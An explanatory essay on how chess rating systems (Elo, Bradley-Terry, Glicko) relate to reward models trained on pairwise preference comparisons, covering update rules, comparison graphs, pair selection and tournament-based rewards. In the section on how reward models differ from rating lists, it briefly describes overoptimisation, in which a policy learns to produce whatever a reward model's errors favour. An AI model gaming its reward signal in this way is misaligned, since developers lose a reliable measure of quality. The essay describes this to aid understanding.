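# What chess and game rating systems teach about reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

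## How match results and preference comparisons become scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers want this number because they train language models by raising a score, and much of what people ask of a language model has no ready-made score. Asking people to score responses directly works badly. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still confidently pick the better of two. Developers therefore collect pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator, either a person or another model, judges one response to be better than another. They fit the reward model to these judgements, then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward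 model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Chess federations faced a similar task much earlier. A game of chess is also a pairwise comparison. It shows which of two players did better on the day but gives no absolute measure of either. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised a way to turn results into ratings, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and the world federation, FIDE, in 1970. Variants of his system now rate Go players, tennis professionals, video gamers and language models. The people who run these systems have decades of experience with ratings that drift or rest on too few games, and with players who manipulate their own ratings.

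Experience with chess and game ratings is relevant to reward models because both use the same statistical model. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early RLHF paper, fitted a reward function to people's choices between pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. It compares a difference in predicted reward to a difference in Elo points, since the first gives the probability that a person prefers one clip to the other and the second gives the probability that one player beats the other.

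### The Bradley-Terry model and the Elo update

The shared model dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Every item i has a strength p(i) greater than zero, and its chance of beating item j is its share of the two strengths together:

P(i beats j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

An item twice as strong as its opponent wins two times in three. If s(i) stands for the natural logarithm of p(i), the same formula becomes

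P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j)))) = σ(s(i) − s(j))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 50 to every score changes no predictions. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no natural zero and is meaningful only relative to other scores.

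Elo ratings use the same curve in different units. The expected score of player A against player B is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

where R is a rating, and a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The 10 and the 400 are conventions, which together make a lead of 400 points worth odds of ten to one. After the game the system corrects A's rating by the gap between the actual result S(A) and the expected one:

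new R(A) = R(A) + K × (S(A) − E(A))

The multiplier K, the K-factor, sets how far one result moves a rating.

Suppose a player rated 1600 beats one rated 1500, with K = 20. The winner's expected score was 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64, so the winner gains 20 × (1 − 0.64) = 7.2 points and the loser drops by the same amount. Their new ratings are 1607.2 and 1492.8. If the higher-rated player had lost, 12.8 points would have gone to the lower-rated player, and a draw would have transferred 2.8. Upsets therefore change ratings more than expected results do. FIDE uses a K of 10 for its top players, so no single game can change their rating by more than 10 points. Newcomers get a larger K because FIDE knows less about them.

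Elo assumed that a player's performance follows a normal curve, and FIDE still uses his table. For a 100-point lead, the normal and logistic curves both give an expected score of 0.64, and they seldom differ enough to matter in practice. The logistic curve is easier to analyse and is the basis for reward models.

### Elo as a learning algorithm

The Elo correction is a step of machine learning. Log loss measures how bad a prediction was. If the model gave A a probability p of winning, the loss is −ln p when A wins and −ln(1 − p) when A loses, so it penalizes a confident wrong prediction far more than a cautious one. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood means finding the scores that minimize the sum of these losses over all games.

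Now differentiate the loss of a single game with respect to A's score. The slope comes out as p − S(A), whichever way the game went. To reduce the loss, one moves A's score against the slope by some small step size η:

new s(A) = s(A) + η × (S(A) − p)

B's score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Apart from the units, this is the Elo update. One unit of s equals 400 / ln 10 Elo points, or about 174, so a K-factor of 20 is a step size of 0.115. The method is also stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which takes one example at a time and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss.

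Several researchers have noticed this equivalence. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) treats K as the learning rate of a gradient update, which can be tuned on data. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) describes Elo as gradient descent with a fixed step size and shows that it learns Bradley-Terry scores at a rate competitive with the best known methods. But the equivalence depends on the logistic curve. According to *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021), Elo's original rule, which used the normal curve, lacks a factor that a true gradient step would have.

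The gradient view also explains why Elo works on games that violate its assumptions, as most seem to. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of real results, including online chess, professional tennis and votes comparing language models. The test fitted scores on some of the games, then checked whether adding those scores to a fresh Bradley-Terry fit improved predictions of the remaining games. It did in all eight sets, which should not happen if the model is correct.

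Yet Elo and its close relatives predicted the next result better than more flexible systems in six of the eight, including chess and tennis. In tennis, Elo's average log loss was 0.624, while a table of past win rates for each pair of players scored 0.682, hardly better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. Tang and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. Elo's gradient descent updates keep its total loss close to that of the best fixed set of Bradley-Terry scores, even when no such set is right. When each player has few games, a model with one number per player has less to estimate and so makes smaller errors. When there were many games per player, the more flexible systems predicted better. A score can therefore give useful predictions even if the formula behind it is false, so a reward model's accuracy does not show that its formula is true.

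### One game at a time or all at once

Updating ratings after each game makes the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1500 with K = 20, and each wins once. If A wins first, the ratings go to 1510 and 1490. B's win then counts as a mild upset, so B gains 10.6 points and finishes about a point ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. A batch fit, which finds the scores that minimise the loss over all the games together, rates the two players equal in both cases. It also needs no starting rating.

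A one-point difference is negligible, but the effect grows over a long run of games. A little algebra shows that when two nearly equal opponents play only each other, the gap between their ratings fluctuates around its true value with a standard deviation of roughly √(174K). At K = 16 that is about 53 points, however many games they play, because each game loses most of its influence after a few dozen more. A batch fit to 1,000 such games has a standard error of about 11 points. For comparison, a true win rate of 51% corresponds to a gap of 7 points, 55% to 35 points and 60% to 70 points.

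In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how the order of games affects language models' Elo ratings, at a time when many researchers were using Elo to rank them. They simulated 1,000 games between two models with fixed win rates, then recalculated the ratings with the same results in up to 10,000 different orders, starting both models at 1400 each time. The ratings were stable when one model won at least 60% of the games. When the win rate was near 50%, a single ordering could put the weaker model on top, and a larger K (they tried 1 to 64) made this worse. Averaging over 100 or more orderings mostly fixed the problem.

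In one simulation by Boubdir and colleagues, model A beat model B in 51% of games, and B beat a third model, C, in 75%. With K = 16, a single ordering of the games left B 41 points above A, while the average over 100 orderings put A 7 points above B, almost exactly the gap that a 51% win rate implies. At K = 1, even the averaged ratings put B 20 points ahead, because such small updates had not yet moved the ratings to their correct values. Human votes showed a similar pattern. Neither the order nor K made much difference for two models with a 64–36 split, but a single ordering was unreliable for two that split 51–49. Boubdir and colleagues recommended averaging over at least 100 orderings, with a small K for closely matched models and a larger K where the gap is clear.

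Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer, ran into the same problem. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the research group behind the site began with ordinary Elo and saw the ratings vary considerably. It experimented with K and for a while averaged the ratings from 1,000 reshuffled orderings of the votes. In December 2023 it switched to a batch Bradley-Terry fit for two reasons. The group holds every vote in one place, so unlike a chess federation, it doesn't have to update ratings as results arrive from around the world. A language model with fixed weights also doesn't improve or decline the way chess players do.

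The second reason has exceptions, since a company can alter a model behind its public interface without notice. When LMSYS separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had been counting as one, their scores were 1201 and 1152. More generally, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil observe in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a score updated after each game never converges, which is useful when the player or model being rated is changing but a drawback otherwise.

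The leaderboard, which became LMArena and is now Arena, still uses a batch fit. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source program that computes it, fits the Bradley-Terry model to a whole set of votes at once and adds confidence intervals. Fitting this model is a form of logistic regression, so the operators can add terms to it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two terms they added in May, after a new way of collecting votes introduced two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The added terms correct for both biases, which would otherwise affect the models' scores.

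The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of rating methods for language models. The researchers found that Elo's rankings depended heavily on the user's settings, and that Bradley-Terry, a batch fit, was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. They got the most consistent results from Glicko, a descendant of Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating.

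### The reward model's loss and its units

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. Each training example consists of a prompt, the response the annotator chose and the response the annotator rejected. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard loss for one such example:

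loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

This is the log loss of a Bradley-Terry prediction for a game that the chosen response won. If the network scores the chosen response at 2 and the rejected one at 1, the predicted probability of the actual outcome is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The loss pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's in proportion to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. An Elo rating follows the same rule, changing in proportion to the actual result minus the expected result.

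Like the batch fit, this training tries to reduce the average loss over a whole dataset. But its method is closer to Elo, because the network learns from small groups of comparisons in succession and, according to Lambert, most commonly goes through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

Because chess ratings and reward models share a formula, their units can be converted. A reward gap is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A gap of 1 corresponds to a predicted win probability of 73%, or about 174 Elo points, and a gap of 2 corresponds to 88%, or 347 points. A 400-point lead, which corresponds to ten-to-one odds in chess, equals a reward gap of 2.3. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe Arena's published scores as fitted coefficients multiplied by 400, plus 1,000. That matches the chess scale only if the fit used powers of 10 instead of powers of e. Applying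 the same conversion to a reward model's raw scores would give a response with a 73% predicted win probability an apparent lead of 400 points instead of about 174.

The correspondence between the two fields then runs as follows.

| Rating system | Reward modelling | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Response to a prompt | The item that receives a score |
| Game | Pairwise comparison | One noisy result between two items |
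| Referee | Annotator | Whoever declares the winner |
| Rating difference | Reward gap | Fixes the predicted win probability |
| K-factor | Learning rate | How far one result moves the scores |
| Rating list | Reward model | Where one looks up a score |

The analogy is weakest in the referee's row. The rules of chess settle whether a position is checkmate, but two reasonable annotators may disagree about which answer is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may prefer a response because it is longer, or reward a confident tone when the content is wrong. A reward model fitted to such judgements learns to predict which response will win a comparison, much as a chess rating predicts which player will win. Winning is the goal in chess, but the response that annotators prefer may not be the better one.

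### Where reward models differ from rating lists

Three further differences affect how much of the experience with game ratings applies to reward models. The first is the amount of evidence behind each score. In the data that Tang and colleagues assembled, an online chess player had about 125 games on average and a language model in the Arena about 23,000. A response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison. Some datasets have more comparisons per response. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. But the annotators compared only responses to the same prompt, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt.

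If each response had its own separate rating, as a chess player does, a single comparison would be useless. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so the best-fitting score for a response that won its only comparison would be infinitely far above the loser's. A reward model avoids this problem because the same network weights produce all its scores, so what it learns from one pair must also work for every other pair. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) examine whether the Bradley-Terry model still suits these conditions. They prove that such networks approach the true reward at a definite rate as data accumulate. They also argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so other training objectives would also work. Correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several responses, but it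 may not be enough for training a policy, where the size of a score can affect how strongly the policy shifts towards a response.

The network must also score responses that nobody has compared. A chess federation has no rating for someone who has never played a rated game, and Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before a model goes on its leaderboard (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). A reward model has no such threshold. It returns a score for any text, and the score doesn't show whether the text resembles thousands of responses in the training data or none of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the score away from the comparisons as "learned rather than observed". The same shared weights that make a single comparison useful also produce these scores. Each training comparison changes the weights and so can change the score of every possible response, whereas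 a chess result directly changes only two ratings.

The last difference is how the score is used. A chess player who wants a higher rating normally has to win games, and each game provides new evidence of the player's strength. During training, a policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert notes that this cycle often runs for thousands or millions of batches. No annotator has to check the new responses, so an error in the reward model can go uncorrected while the policy learns to produce more of whatever the error favours. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a frozen copy of the original policy. This limits overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

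Reward models trained on comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. Lambert divides the later training of language models into instruction tuning, preference tuning, which RLHF dominates, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a test on code. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert writes that preferences are used where there is no right answer to check, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Many developers also prompt a language model to act as a judge, either to label pairs in place of human annotators or to replace the reward model, though Lambert reports that such judges tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Developers can also use a checker to create comparisons, by pairing a correct solution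 with an incorrect one, and train on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The leading companies publish little about how they divide the work among these methods, but the Bradley-Terry objective remains the most common for reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

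## Choosing which responses to compare

Two chess clubs that never play each other can each keep an accurate rating list, but nobody can tell from the lists whether a 1700 in one club is stronger than a 1600 in the other. Adding 200 points to every member of one club would not change any prediction about games within either club. If both clubs start their members at 1500 and use the same K, both averages stay at 1500 because each game only transfers points between players, even if one club is all grandmasters and the other is all beginners.

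In a comparison graph, each point is an item, such as a player or a response, and each link is a comparison between two items. If the graph splits into separate pieces, each piece has its own arbitrary zero, so scores from different pieces can't be compared until new comparisons link them. In chess, the shape of the graph depends mostly on who enters which tournament, but the developer of a reward model can choose every pair.

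### When finite scores exist

Finite Bradley-Terry scores require more than a connected graph. However the items are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Suppose no item in group A has ever beaten an item in group B. Raising every score in B by the same amount improves every prediction between the groups and changes none within them, so the loss keeps falling and no finite scores minimize it. Sun and Shen trace the theory of when Bradley-Terry scores are identifiable to a 1957 paper by L. R. Ford.

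Suppose there are four items, A, B, C and D. A and B have each beaten the other once, and so have C and D. A has also beaten C, and B has beaten D. The comparison graph is connected, but neither C nor D has a win over A or B. By symmetry, the fit gives A and B one score and C and D another. If A and B's score is higher by 1, the total log loss over the six games is 3.40. With a lead of 2 it is 3.03, and with a lead of 5 it is 2.79. The loss keeps falling toward 2.77 as the lead grows but never reaches it, so no finite lead is best.

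Now suppose D beats B once. Every split then has wins in both directions, so the best fit is finite, with ratings of 0.65 for A, 0.22 for B, −0.22 for D and −0.65 for C. This one upset lowers the predicted chance that A beats C from 100% to 79%.

### A separate zero for every prompt

Preference datasets almost always fail this condition. When each response is compared only once, it is connected to just one other response, and one of the two has never won. Sun and Shen cite a lower bound on the number of random comparisons needed to recover N separate scores, which grows as N log N. For 80,000 responses, that is about 900,000 comparisons, up to a constant factor, but comparing each response once yields only 40,000.

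Shared weights let a reward model cope with so few comparisons, but they do not supply a common zero. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, one can add any amount c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The amount cancels in every reward gap, so r′ has exactly the same training loss as r.

Suppose one prompt asks how vaccines work and another asks for a limerick about a cat. A reward model scores two explanations at 2.0 and 1.0 and two limericks at 0.5 and −1.5. A second reward model gives the explanations the same scores but adds a constant of 3 to both limerick scores, making them 3.5 and 1.5. Both models have a loss of 0.31 on the first pair and 0.13 on the second, but the first ranks the better limerick below both explanations and the second ranks it above them. More comparisons within each prompt could not show which model is right.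 A real network cannot set the constant for each prompt freely, because the same weights produce all its scores, and similar prompts probably get similar constants, but the training data still contain no direct evidence about what those constants should be.

The constant is harmless when a developer compares only responses to the same prompt, as in picking the best of several answers or training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, which removes the constant. A developer can also safely compare two policies by their average reward if both answer the same prompts.

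A score threshold, however, can select different responses under the two models. A developer who keeps every response that scores above 1.2 as training data would keep one explanation and no limericks under the first model, but one explanation and both limericks under the second. The same problem affects filtering a mixed dataset by score and using scores to find the prompts that a policy handles worst. Using a language model to grade one response at a time may not solve this problem. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tournament-GRPO* that such grades may be poorly calibrated across prompts, so the same number can stand for different levels of quality.

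### Comparing responses to different prompts

In chess, the remedy is to have the clubs play each other. For reward models, this means comparing responses to different prompts. Sun and Shen argue that the Bradley-Terry model allows such comparisons, and that they should also produce more accurate labels.

Sun and Shen assume that an annotator picks the better response with probability σ(β × gap), where β is the annotator's skill and the gap is the true difference in quality. If the quality of the responses to a prompt follows a normal curve with variance v, the share of correct labels depends only on β²v. It is 67.5% when β²v is 1, 72.5% when it is 2, 77.8% when it is 4 and 84.3% when it is 10. Some prompts get better responses than others, so random pairs from different prompts tend to have wider gaps. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality varies within a prompt, cross-prompt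 pairing has the same effect as doubling v, which raises the share from 67.5% to 72.5% when β²v starts at 1. Sun and Shen prove that cross-prompt pairing never lowers the expected share of correct labels for a broad class of symmetric, single-peaked quality distributions.

The experiments compared reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs, which are responses to two different prompts, with reward models trained on same-prompt pairs. They used two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with responses from six language models. Each training set had 40,000 pairs. An existing reward model, whose scores were treated as the truth, supplied the labels, with errors more likely when the two scores were close. Each new reward model was then used to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the existing model's scores showed how good the pick was. Cross-prompt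 pairs gave better results than same-prompt pairs across the datasets, language models and three kinds of reward model.

Cross-prompt pairs helped more when the same-prompt responses were closer in quality. When Sun and Shen paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and adding cross-prompt pairs helped substantially. Cross-prompt pairs made little difference when the best response was paired with the worst. Random same-prompt pairs differed about as little as the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference datasets contain many near ties.

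The simulation probably overstates how well the method works, because it assumes that a labeller's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two scores. A person asked the unusual question of whether a fairly good limerick is better than a mediocre explanation of vaccines may choose the kind of task they prefer. If the labelling model itself learned from same-prompt pairs, its cross-prompt labels also include the arbitrary constant it adds to each prompt's scores. The experiment also does not show that cross-prompt labels make thresholds trustworthy, because picking the best of 500 responses tests only the order within a prompt.

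### Connectivity, margin and the choice of pairs

The choice of pairs affects the scores even when the graph is connected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the annotators' true preferences. The mismatch for each pair of responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities, which is the extra log loss from using the predicted probability instead of the true one. Training minimises the average mismatch, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the weights do not matter with enough data, because one set of scores gives the right probability for every compared pair. Otherwise, the pairs that appear most often have the most influence on the scores.

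The choice of which pairs to compare can change a reward model's predictions substantially, even when annotators' preferences stay the same. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 75% of the time. No Bradley-Terry scores fit all three rates, because 75% for A over B and for B over C implies 90% for A over C. If the dataset never compares A with C, the fitted model predicts 90% for that pair. If it compares all three pairs equally often, the model predicts 82% for A over C and 68% for A over B. If it compares A with C ten times as often as each other pair, the predictions are 76% and 64%.

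Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on artificial data. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no scores could fit them, while keeping the same projection. With 131,072 comparisons, training produced nearly the same scores on both versions. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points on the original preferences and 6.6 on the altered ones, and more data could not remove all of the error on the altered ones.

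They also say that Bradley-Terry scores can represent the resulting preferences if, for each prompt, one process generates the chosen response and another independently generates the rejected one. Creating the chosen response by editing the rejected one breaks this independence, so developers who build pairs that way have more reason to doubt that the model fits.

According to Pukdee and colleagues, how quickly a reward model learns depends on two properties of the data, margin and connectivity. Margin is the true gap in score between two responses. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons constrain the scores that will be needed later. For an ordinary rating list, it is a standard measure of how hard the graph of comparisons is to cut in two (the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix), and it is zero when the graph is already in pieces. It depends on the arrangement of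 the comparisons as well as their number. Four items linked in a chain by three comparisons have a value of 0.59, while three comparisons that all involve one central item give a value of 1. For a neural network, connectivity is low when the network could represent two score functions that nearly agree on every training pair but disagree on the responses where developers will use them. The bound on the error in the estimated gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity, and a wide margin keeps a moderate error from reversing the order of two responses.

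To check this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, then tested all four on prompts from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
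| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but beats the two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which connect poorly to general-purpose prompts. UltraFeedback does best, with wide margins and fairly high connectivity, but it also benefits from matching the test. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margins, connectivity and similarity to the test. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy. In simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, so the measure is more useful for flagging weak datasets than as something to maximize.

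### How much one comparison reveals

Matchmakers usually pair players of similar strength, which makes statistical sense because such games provide the most information about the gap in strength. The Fisher information from one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins. This is 0.25 for equals, 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time and 0.01 at 99%. After 100 games, the standard error of the gap is 0.20 (35 Elo points) for equals and 0.33 (58 points) when one side wins 90% of the time. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) makes the same point with the example of a game between a world chess champion and a novice, which reveals little about either player's ability.

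Estimating the size of the gap between two sides requires close games, but finding out which side is better is easier when the gap is wide. If five annotators each have a 90% chance of choosing the better response, the majority is right 99% of the time, compared with only 59% if each has a 55% chance. A developer who only needs the correct order should therefore not spend the whole budget on near ties.

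Training a reward model adjusts weights that many responses share. Shen and colleagues treat the last layer as a weighted sum of features, so the information a comparison gives about those weights depends on both p(1 − p) and how much the two responses' features differ. Two almost identical responses have p close to one half, but comparing them gives almost no information about the weights.

If the reward is a weight times a single feature, the information a comparison gives about the weight is proportional to gap² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. This quantity is zero for a gap of zero, rises to 0.20 for a gap of 1, peaks at 0.44 for a gap of 2.4, and falls to 0.17 for a gap of 5. The best pair in this simple model is therefore quite lopsided, with the better response winning 92% of the time. Real reward models have thousands of features, and a pair can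 differ in many of them while remaining close in reward, so the best gap is usually smaller.

### Random, Swiss and knockout pairing

Random pairing needs no scores in advance, and annotators can label all the pairs at once, but many of the pairs may be uninformative. A Swiss tournament, the usual format for large chess events, pairs players with similar records in each round and avoids rematches. A knockout removes each loser. Among eight players, a full round robin takes 28 games, a three-round Swiss takes 12 and a knockout takes 7.

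*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compares pairing methods in a simulation with 100 items. With about 550 comparisons, random pairing did better when followed by a Bradley-Terry fit than with Elo, and only the full Swiss methods beat that combination. The best method was a Swiss variant that chooses pairs by p(1 − p). In a second experiment, random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake this variant, which used just under 2,500 on average. The paper gives about 550 for the same variant in the first experiment, so the exact reduction in comparisons is unclear.

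These results apply only partly to reward models. The simulation gave each item its own score and compared it many times, as a chess federation does with players, but it did not train a reward model. A Swiss schedule also requires annotators to finish one round before starting the next. That delay may be acceptable for a small set of responses that a developer wants to rank accurately. If each response in a dataset is compared only once, there are no earlier results to base the pairings on, unless a reward model supplies provisional scores.

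Knockouts also fail the condition for finite scores, because the champion never loses and so has an infinite Bradley-Terry score. A three-round Swiss among eight players has the same problem, since it ends with one unbeaten player and one who has lost every game. Organisers of both formats instead rank players by finishing position, or by wins with a tie-break such as the Buchholz score, which is the sum of the opponents' wins. A random knockout draw is also unfair to strong players. Even if the better player always wins, the second-best of eight has a 3/7 chance of meeting the best before the final. Seeding reduces this risk by using earlier results to keep the strongest players apart.

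### Tournaments as a training signal

Since 2025, several research teams have used tournaments to produce rewards without first fitting a reward model. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, a judge model compares them, and their final ranks determine the rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, give the response ranked k out of N (counting from 0) a reward of 1 − k/(N − 1), so the first gets 1 and the last gets 0. They adopted this method because a judge that scored one response at a time gave good responses nearly the same score, often between 0.8 and 0.9, and random variation in the scores was about as large as the differences between responses.

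Researchers trained a travel-planning model using each of five tournament formats to rank responses in groups of eight, then measured how often its plans beat a fixed set of baseline plans. In the seeded knockout, each response is first compared with an "anchor", the response the model produces when it always picks the likeliest next word, and the results determine the bracket.

| Format | Matches per group | Win rate |
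|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% |
| Every response against the anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout used half as many matches as the round robin and performed nearly as well. But with 250 test prompts, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points, so the order of the formats is uncertain. The improvement over the starting model is much clearer. In the main experiment, the tournament method reached 41.8%, while GRPO with one-at-a-time scores stayed at 16.4%. Part of that difference may be because the tournament judge was also given the model's reasoning and tool use, while the other judge was given only the final answer.

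Yang and colleagues tested repeated knockout tournaments for training a model to write research reports. Their best setting scored 55.1 on a report-writing benchmark, against 50.6 for comparing all pairs and 50.7 for the best method using absolute scores. But four of the ten tournament settings scored below 50.7, and adding repeats did not consistently improve results. The same judge model provided the training rewards and graded the final reports, which could favour any method that fits the judge's scoring patterns.

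Tournament rewards, like ratings, have no fixed zero point. Under the formula of Zhang and colleagues, the average reward in every group is exactly one half, however good or bad the responses are. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that the reward curve cannot show whether training is making progress, and they use a separate benchmark instead.

Other projects choose formats according to the resources each comparison takes. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software agents, compares all pairs in groups of fewer than five attempts and uses a Swiss-style schedule for larger groups. It compares successes only with successes and failures only with failures, because code tests already rank successes above failures. *WATERFALL* (2026) ranks candidate reward functions by the behaviour they produce, using up to five Swiss rounds judged from video alone. *ArenaFlow* (2026) reuses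 the seeded knockout for training agents. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks language models as therapists, reports that four Swiss rounds gave nearly the same order as a round robin at about twice the efficiency.

Elo ratings suit a population that keeps changing. In *Tournament of Prompts*, Nair, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) evolve instructions for a language model. They pair instructions at random, have a model debate which output is better, and update the instructions' Elo ratings. A new instruction starts at 1000 and would lose its place to established ones before it had been compared enough times, so they reserve part of each generation for new instructions. They also describe earlier work on reward reasoning models, which used Elo ratings and knockout tournaments to produce training rewards.

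### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

A developer can use the current reward model to choose the most informative comparisons, rather than following a tournament schedule. Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules with three language models and simulated labels. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, used the rule to choose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates, and retrained the reward model. Two versions of D-optimal design, a classical method that chooses the set of pairs with the most information about the last layer's weights, gave the most accurate and stable results. This method favours varied pairs with uncertain outcomes, and in a two-dimensional illustration it often compared many items with the same one. In that illustration, choosing only the pairs with a predicted win probability closest to 50% behaved much like random selection. Smaller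 batches improved the D-optimal methods, and allowing pairs from different prompts generally made all the rules more efficient.

A predicted probability of 50% can mean that the two responses are equally good or that the reward model is uncertain which is better. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) separates these cases by sampling many plausible reward models. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the result of the comparison provides 0.53 bits of information about which models are right, but it provides none if they all predict 50%. The experiments use simulated control tasks, not language models, and the method depends on a good estimate of the reward model's uncertainty.

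Every selective schedule also changes the weights in the projection that Pukdee and colleagues describe. In the example with A, B and C, a schedule that favours close pairs will mostly compare A with B and B with C. The predicted chance that A beats C then moves towards 90%, although annotators prefer A only 75% of the time. Uneven matchmaking can even change the order of Elo ratings when preferences do not fit the model. Chess players sometimes choose opponents to gain points, but the developer of a reward model chooses which responses to compare and so controls this source of error. Setting aside a random sample of pairs for testing would expose the error, because the sample includes the lopsided comparisons that the schedule avoids.

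## Fitting scores from few comparisons and checking the probabilities

A chess newcomer who wins their first five rated games has an infinite Bradley-Terry score, like any competitor who has never lost. Glickman, the statistician who devised the Glicko system, points out in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) that this score fits the data but predicts badly, because five wins are too few to rule out a loss in the sixth game.

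### Hypothetical draws

One remedy is to add two draws against an imaginary opponent, rated 1800 for example, to the newcomer's record. If the newcomer won all five real games against opponents also rated 1800, the score becomes 6 points out of 7. Those odds of six to one correspond to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(6) = 311 points, so the rating is 2111. A newcomer with one win from one game would get 1920, and one who lost all five games would get 1489. The draws matter less as real games accumulate. They lower the rating of a player who scores 3 out of 4 from 1991 to 1920, but that of a player who scores 75 out of 100 only from 1991 to 1986.

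The two draws act as a prior, an assumption about the newcomer's strength before any games. A draw counts as half a win and half a loss, so two draws multiply the likelihood by p(1 − p), where p = σ(s) and s is the newcomer's score relative to the imaginary opponent. This product, as a function of s, is the bell-shaped density of a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 1.81, or 315 Elo points. Adding the draws is therefore the same as assuming that newcomers' strengths follow this distribution, centred on 1800. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) starts with a prior that treats every chance of beating an average player, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, and shows that this amounts to adding one fictitious win and one fictitious loss, which has the same effect as two draws.

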